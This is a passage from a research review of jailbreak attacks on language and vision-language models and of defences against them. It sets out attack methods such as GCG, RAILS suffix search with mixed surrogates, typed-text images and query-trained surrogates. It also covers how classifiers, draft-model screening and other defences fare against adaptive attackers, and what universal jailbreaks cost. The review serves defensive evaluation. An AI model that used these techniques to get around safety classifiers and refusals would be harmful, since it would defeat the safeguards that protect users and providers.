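Other methods change a VLM's internal activations while it runs. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) describes CARE, which identifies activations linked to unsafe answers and projects them towards safer directions. Several PGD attacks on a LLaVA model succeeded 12.4% of the time on average with CARE, compared with 48.7% with an earlier method of the same kind. Such results apply to a white-box attacker only if the attacks used gradients from the model with the defence in place.

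### Classifiers around the model

A provider can screen requests to a chatbot with one classifier and its replies with another. The classifiers don't change the chatbot, and an attack has to get past both. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences, singly and in combination. They started with 19 attacks that need no access to the target, including transferred GCG suffixes, and chose five representative ones for the main comparison. The table shows the average relative reduction in attack success and the relative change in answer quality.

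| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard classifier on requests | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| WildGuard classifier on replies | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Two classifiers on requests | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Two on requests, a reminder, three on replies | 97.4% | −9.2% |

The perplexity filter did badly here, probably because most of the five attacks use readable text. The largest combination added about two seconds to each reply and needed models with 43 billion parameters in total. It also reduced attack success on two newer small models, by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But it rejected about 8% of a set of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, while the undefended system rejected none of them. The two request classifiers alone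 rejected 1.2% of these requests and reduced attack success by 90.4% and 84.8% on the two models, respectively.

Transferred suffixes are a weak test of any defence on recent models. In Luo and Han's initial tests without added defences, GCG suffixes succeeded on 2% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 within 15 tries, compared with 5% for the plain requests. In pilot runs, attacks on the leading closed models succeeded so rarely that a defence could have reduced the success rate only slightly.

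Luo and Han chose attacks based on their success against undefended models, but classifiers do worse against attacks designed to fool them. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested image attacks designed to fool both a harmfulness detector and the model behind it, Qwen3-VL-8B. The success rate rose from 25.6% with no perturbation to 38.2% at ε = 4 and 46.8% at ε = 16. A detector made more robust to perturbations lowered the success rate at ε = 16 to 40.8%, reversing less than a third of the increase.

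### Screening prompts with small models

Checking the reply as well as the request gives a classifier more evidence, but the provider has to generate the whole reply first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes using transfer to avoid this. If a jailbreak made for a large model often works on a tiny one, the provider can try each prompt on the tiny model before the large one.

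The tiny model writes 20 draft replies, and Llama Guard checks each one. If more than 15% of the drafts (at least four) are unsafe, the provider refuses the request without running the large model. The provider can therefore detect an attack even if it only sometimes works on the tiny model. If each draft had an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, the system would block the prompt 59% of the time. If the chance were 1%, as it might be for a harmless request, the system would block it about 0.004% of the time.

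Cai and colleagues generated attacks on three models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and used draft models with 125 or 135 million parameters. GCG prompts transferred to these small models up to 88% of the time. AutoDAN's readable prompts transferred at most 53% of the time and usually less than 20%. The defence also helped more against GCG. Compared with showing Llama Guard only the prompt, using the better draft model reduced the share of attacks that got through by an average of 57% for GCG, but only 7.7% for AutoDAN. The system and Llama Guard alone each accepted 98% of harmless prompts, while a perplexity filter accepted 88%. Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas checking finished replies took up to 334 seconds on the slowest model.

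Some of these detections may not depend on the attack transferring. The better draft model, OPT-125M, has no safety training, so it may write unsafe text in response to a harmful request even without a suffix. That would still be useful to the provider and could catch attacks that don't transfer.

An attacker who knows about the draft model would look for prompts that affect the large model but leave the small one's replies harmless. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, but they didn't test it. Suffixes have transferred between models with different tokenisers, so the difference may not prevent this attack either.

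### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of old attacks shows how it performs against attackers who don't know about it. Once a provider deploys the defence, attackers can study its design, try many variations of an attack and keep whatever works. Security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues report that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image-classifier defences published at leading conferences.

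They found that most research on language models had gone back to weaker tests, using old jailbreak prompts or running GCG without adapting it to the defence. They therefore tuned an attack to each of 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The defences covered both jailbreaks and prompt injection and were tested on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

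| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's own instructions | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt harmful internal states | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
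| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers that screen inputs | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that screens inputs | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The benchmark's fixed attacks, by contrast, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. A low score on a fixed test was therefore almost useless for predicting how a defence would do against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so judge errors don't explain the results.

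Most of these attacks didn't use gradients. Language models wrote the prompts and revised them using feedback from the target. The only reported gradient attack had a 96% success rate against RPO, slightly below the 98% for an attack without gradients. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. In their competition with more than 500 people, the participants collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated search. A defence that resists gradient attacks may therefore still be easy to break with ordinary language.

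The success rate of the same attack can change greatly with the target model's system prompt. Park and colleagues prepared attacks under a default setting, then gave the target model ordinary system prompts that assigned it a personality and were unrelated to safety. In the most extreme case, the success rate of an attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. In another case, on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. A defence tested with a single system prompt may therefore do much better or worse in a real product that uses a different one.

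The most that researchers can report in a defence's favour is that serious attempts to break it failed.

### What slows down an attacker with the weights?

Perplexity filters, paraphrasing, purification and classifiers protect a service only while its provider runs them. They are well suited to stopping transferred attacks, because the attacker prepared the input on a different model and may not know which checks it will face. Jain and colleagues consider this the more realistic setting for commercial chatbots, and note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also rely partly on keeping their models secret.

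Adversarial training and circuit breakers stay in place when someone downloads the model, so they can make gradient attacks harder. Circuit breakers did this for GCG and for Rando and colleagues' image attacks. Attacks adapted to these defences still got past them, and the success rates don't measure how much extra computation an attacker needs.

Researchers disagree about how useful it is for a defence to increase the computation an attack needs. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, so a defence that multiplies this again could put attacks out of many people's reach. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Increasing the computation helps most against attackers who need a new attack for every request. It helps less against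 a universal attack, because one search can produce a suffix or image that many people reuse.

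## How much does access to gradients matter in practice?

For text attacks, gradients add little. Searches that use only a model's output probabilities do about as well as GCG, and reworded requests or stock jailbreak templates work on many models with a fraction of the computation. Gradients help more in image attacks, but mainly against the model they were computed on. Against other vision-language models, a picture of typed text can work about as often as an optimised image.

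### Searching with probabilities alone

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, from January 2026, describes RAILS, a search that makes random changes to a suffix and keeps the version with the lowest loss. It needs the probability the model assigns to the target text, but no gradient or handwritten template. The table shows the best success rates on HarmBench requests. The figures for the other attacks come from earlier papers.

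| Attack | What it needs from the attacked model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights | 43.9% | 9.0% | 90.2% |
| RAILS | Output probabilities | 90.2% | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| Random search inside a handwritten template | Output probabilities | 82.0% | 95.0% | 82.9% |
| PAIR | Text replies | 9.8% | 24.4% | 63.4% |

RAILS beat GCG mostly because it chose better among its candidates, not because it avoids gradients. It stores candidates from the whole search, tests 100 of them with a judge, and submits up to 20 that worked. When both methods submitted a single suffix, chosen by its loss after equal computation, RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. With the stored candidates and a stricter loss, RAILS reached 78% with one try. Removing the stricter loss from the full method lowered its success rate by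 only 3 percentage points.

Attackers could use the same trick with GCG. Xiao and colleagues raised the success rates of several GCG-based attacks by changing how the attacks select suffixes and divide the search. Comparisons with the 2023 version of GCG therefore understate what gradient attacks can do.

The gradient helps narrow the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a GCG-style attack on a malware detector. Testing more candidates per step brought only limited gains because the attack had already used the gradient to find the important places to change. The gradient is less useful for language models, since replacing a token can move its embedding a long way.

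RAILS also did better than GCG against a perplexity filter. At a threshold that rejected 5% of real user prompts, RAILS succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG. But it still needs the model's probabilities, which some providers of closed models don't release. Against those models, an attacker has to run RAILS on open surrogates and hope the result transfers.

### Does mixing tokenisers improve transfer?

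Unlike GCG, RAILS can easily combine surrogates that use different tokenizers, because it adds up only their losses. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* calls this the key driver of transfer. The table shows success rates on three closed models from 2023 and 2024. RAILS had up to 20 tries per request.

| Attack and surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
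| RAILS: Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| RAILS: Llama 2, Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| RAILS: Llama 2, Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| RAILS: Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| RAILS: Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| GCG: several surrogates | 53.5% | 19.5% | 12.5% |

Vicuna uses Llama 2's tokeniser and Qwen has its own. Adding Qwen to Llama 2 helped more than adding Vicuna did, which fits the claim. But Qwen was also the better surrogate when used alone, with 22.0% on Gemini compared with 4.9% for Vicuna, so the tokeniser may not be the reason.

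The paper's main evidence is that success on GPT-4 rose from 12.2% to 22.0% when Llama 3 replaced Llama 2, which corresponds to a rise from five to nine successes out of 41 requests. The same replacement lowered success on GPT-3.5 from 82.9% to 61.0%, which is hard to explain if tokenisers drive transfer, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokeniser. No single set of surrogates gave the best result on all three targets, and the set that did best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini did worse than GCG on GPT-4.

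### What the attacks cost

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests. They compared GCG with PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight stock ways of disguising or reframing a request. The table gives the computation in trillions of operations per request, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

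| Attacked model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

On the largest of these models, GCG needed about 10 times as much computation as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates, mainly because each GCG step tries 128 candidate suffixes. Attacking 200 requests on one graphics processor took 3 to 10 hours with GCG and an hour or less with PAIR or the templates. From the smallest model to the largest, the computation grew 20-fold for GCG but less than threefold for the templates.

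These figures favour the templates in two ways. They exclude the human effort of inventing the templates, though an attacker who copies one avoids that effort too. They also include a new GCG search for every request, whereas a universal suffix would need only one search for many requests.

The success rates look high. In a separate test, GCG run for 500 iterations had a success rate of only 6.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, so this judge may have been lenient, or the model may have answered some requests without any attack. The ranking of the three attacks is more reliable than the rates because the same judge scored them all.

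Attackers can lower the cost of an attack by optimising it on a model that is cheaper to run and then transferring it to the target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on one open model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose quickly, then levelled off at 15% and stayed there up to the limit of ten optimisation steps.

### Typed text as a control for optimised images

FigStep writes the harmful request into a picture as ordinary text. Like an optimised image, it attacks a VLM through the image input, but it needs no gradients, so comparing the two helps to show what optimisation adds. Cui and colleagues compared FigStep with their own attack, UltraBreak, on SafeBench.

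| Model | No attack | FigStep | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 18.41% | 44.76% | 81.59% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86% | 69.52% | 72.70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.29% | 53.97% | 60.32% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 80.32% | 47.94% | 88.25% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.37% | 73.02% | 67.94% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.03% | 88.25% | 66.03% |
| Average without the surrogate | 40.57% | 66.54% | 71.05% |

The optimised image was far more effective than FigStep on the surrogate, but its average lead on the other models was less than 5 points. That lead comes entirely from LLaVA, which answered most harmful requests with no attack and fewer with FigStep. Without LLaVA, FigStep leads by 71.19% to 66.75%. SafeBench may suit FigStep well, because the same researchers created both.

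FigStep needs a new image for each request, while UltraBreak uses one image for all of them. Making new images is little trouble for a malicious user, who can type a request into a picture in seconds. A universal image is more useful to a third party who plants one, because someone else will choose the request.

Gradients have a clearer advantage when the attacker wants a model to misperceive a picture. Anyone looking at the picture would see typed text, but the perturbations that made commercial models describe the wrong scene barely changed how it looked to people.

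### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every user has white-box access and can also change the model, which is often easier than searching for a perturbation. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals, and users can disable any monitoring models that come with it. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists fine-tuning and changes to internal activations alongside adversarial prompts.

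Such changes can be very effective, as Dumitrescu and colleagues showed by switching off refusal-related units in two diffusion models. Some users won't need to make them themselves, because others have already released models with the safety training removed, such as Dolphin.

A perturbation is still useful when someone else runs the open model. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on published weights. An attacker can download the same weights and compute exact gradients, but can't fine-tune the company's copy. A perturbation planted in an email then has to work despite the company's system prompt and filters, but it doesn't have to transfer to a different model.

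A developer can't withdraw a vulnerable model after publishing its weights. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* contrasts this with a closed model, which its developer can update, restrict or take offline. A suffix that works on published weights will keep working on every unmodified copy.

### What protects a closed product?

An attacker who optimises on a surrogate can't see how a closed product processes its input. The provider may resize or compress a picture, or put a hidden system prompt before the user's message. Park and colleagues measured how system prompts affect attacks on open models. In one test with 15 role prompts of the kind users share with one another, an attack that succeeded 14% of the time by default gained up to 50 percentage points or lost up to 10, depending on the role. A hidden prompt therefore makes an attack less predictable, but doesn't necessarily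 make it weaker. None of the image-transfer studies isolated the effect of a commercial service's own resizing or compression.

Separate classifiers are the defense with the strongest evidence, at least against attacks not designed to fool them. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* did not test any, so its transfer rates may overstate success against a complete product. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some took much longer to find. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. The institute links this progress to extra layers of protection, including real-time monitoring and better safety training, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

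Updates can also stop an attack from working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Even an update that isn't aimed at an attack may weaken it, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they trained open VLMs for longer. Neither group measured how long a transferred attack keeps working on a commercial product.

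Account monitoring matters most when an attack needs many queries. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) shows how queries can replace access to an image classifier's gradients. The attacker asks the target to label about 300 pictures, trains a small surrogate model to give the same labels, and uses the surrogate's gradients to alter a picture so that the surrogate mislabels it. If the altered picture doesn't fool the target, the attacker adds it to the training data, narrows the search and tries again.

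Chistyakova and Pautov prove that this method finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, under assumptions that include the surrogate confidently matching the target's label on every training picture. The result doesn't cover chatbots, whose answers are much harder to copy than a label. A provider could also notice the repeated queries, but none of the transfer studies measured how often account monitoring stops an attacker.

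The cost of breaking a whole product reflects several of these obstacles at once. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker without the weights would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's software recombined known jailbreak techniques into several hundred thousand prompts. Breaking Grok 4.5 across all the domains tested cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The software found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

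All four developers keep their weights private, but the prices differ more than a hundredfold, so private weights alone don't explain the strongest results. The price estimates assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

### What can developers learn from their own gradients?

A developer can attack its own model with exact gradients, which outsiders can't do if the weights are private. This can expose failures that tests in ordinary language miss. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training. The extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and JailBroken's from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%.

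A developer who tested only with readable prompts would have seen an improvement. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered natural-language attacks, while GCG finds token sequences that the training didn't cover. They could discover this weakness because the weights are public. With a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts could run the same test.

Developers can also test their models with soft prompts, but users of a chat service may be unable to exploit any weakness this reveals.

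A failed gradient attack on text is weak evidence that a model is robust, as Carlini and colleagues' brute-force test showed. Nasr and colleagues note that PGD broke image classifiers' defences more reliably than any person could, but that experts still do better than automated attacks on language models. They therefore recommend that companies also use human testers and tell those testers how the defences work. A failed PGD attack on a VLM's image input is somewhat stronger evidence of robustness, because PGD usually succeeds on undefended models.

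Some developers' published tests use jailbreak text instead of gradients. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes translating harmful requests into several languages, adding jailbreaks to the user or system message, and using another model to check for refusals. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that warning the model about jailbreaks greatly reduced their success. Such tests measure resistance to jailbreaks the company chose, so they may be a poor guide to how well the model resists a new attack optimised on it.

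Government testers sometimes get more access than customers do. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal safety monitors while it tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its classifier system. Testers who can access these parts separately can find out which one stopped an attack, even without gradients.

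*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers and outside evaluators agree on definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Readers of a safety report could then tell whether testers who found no jailbreak had used the model's gradients or had only seen its replies.
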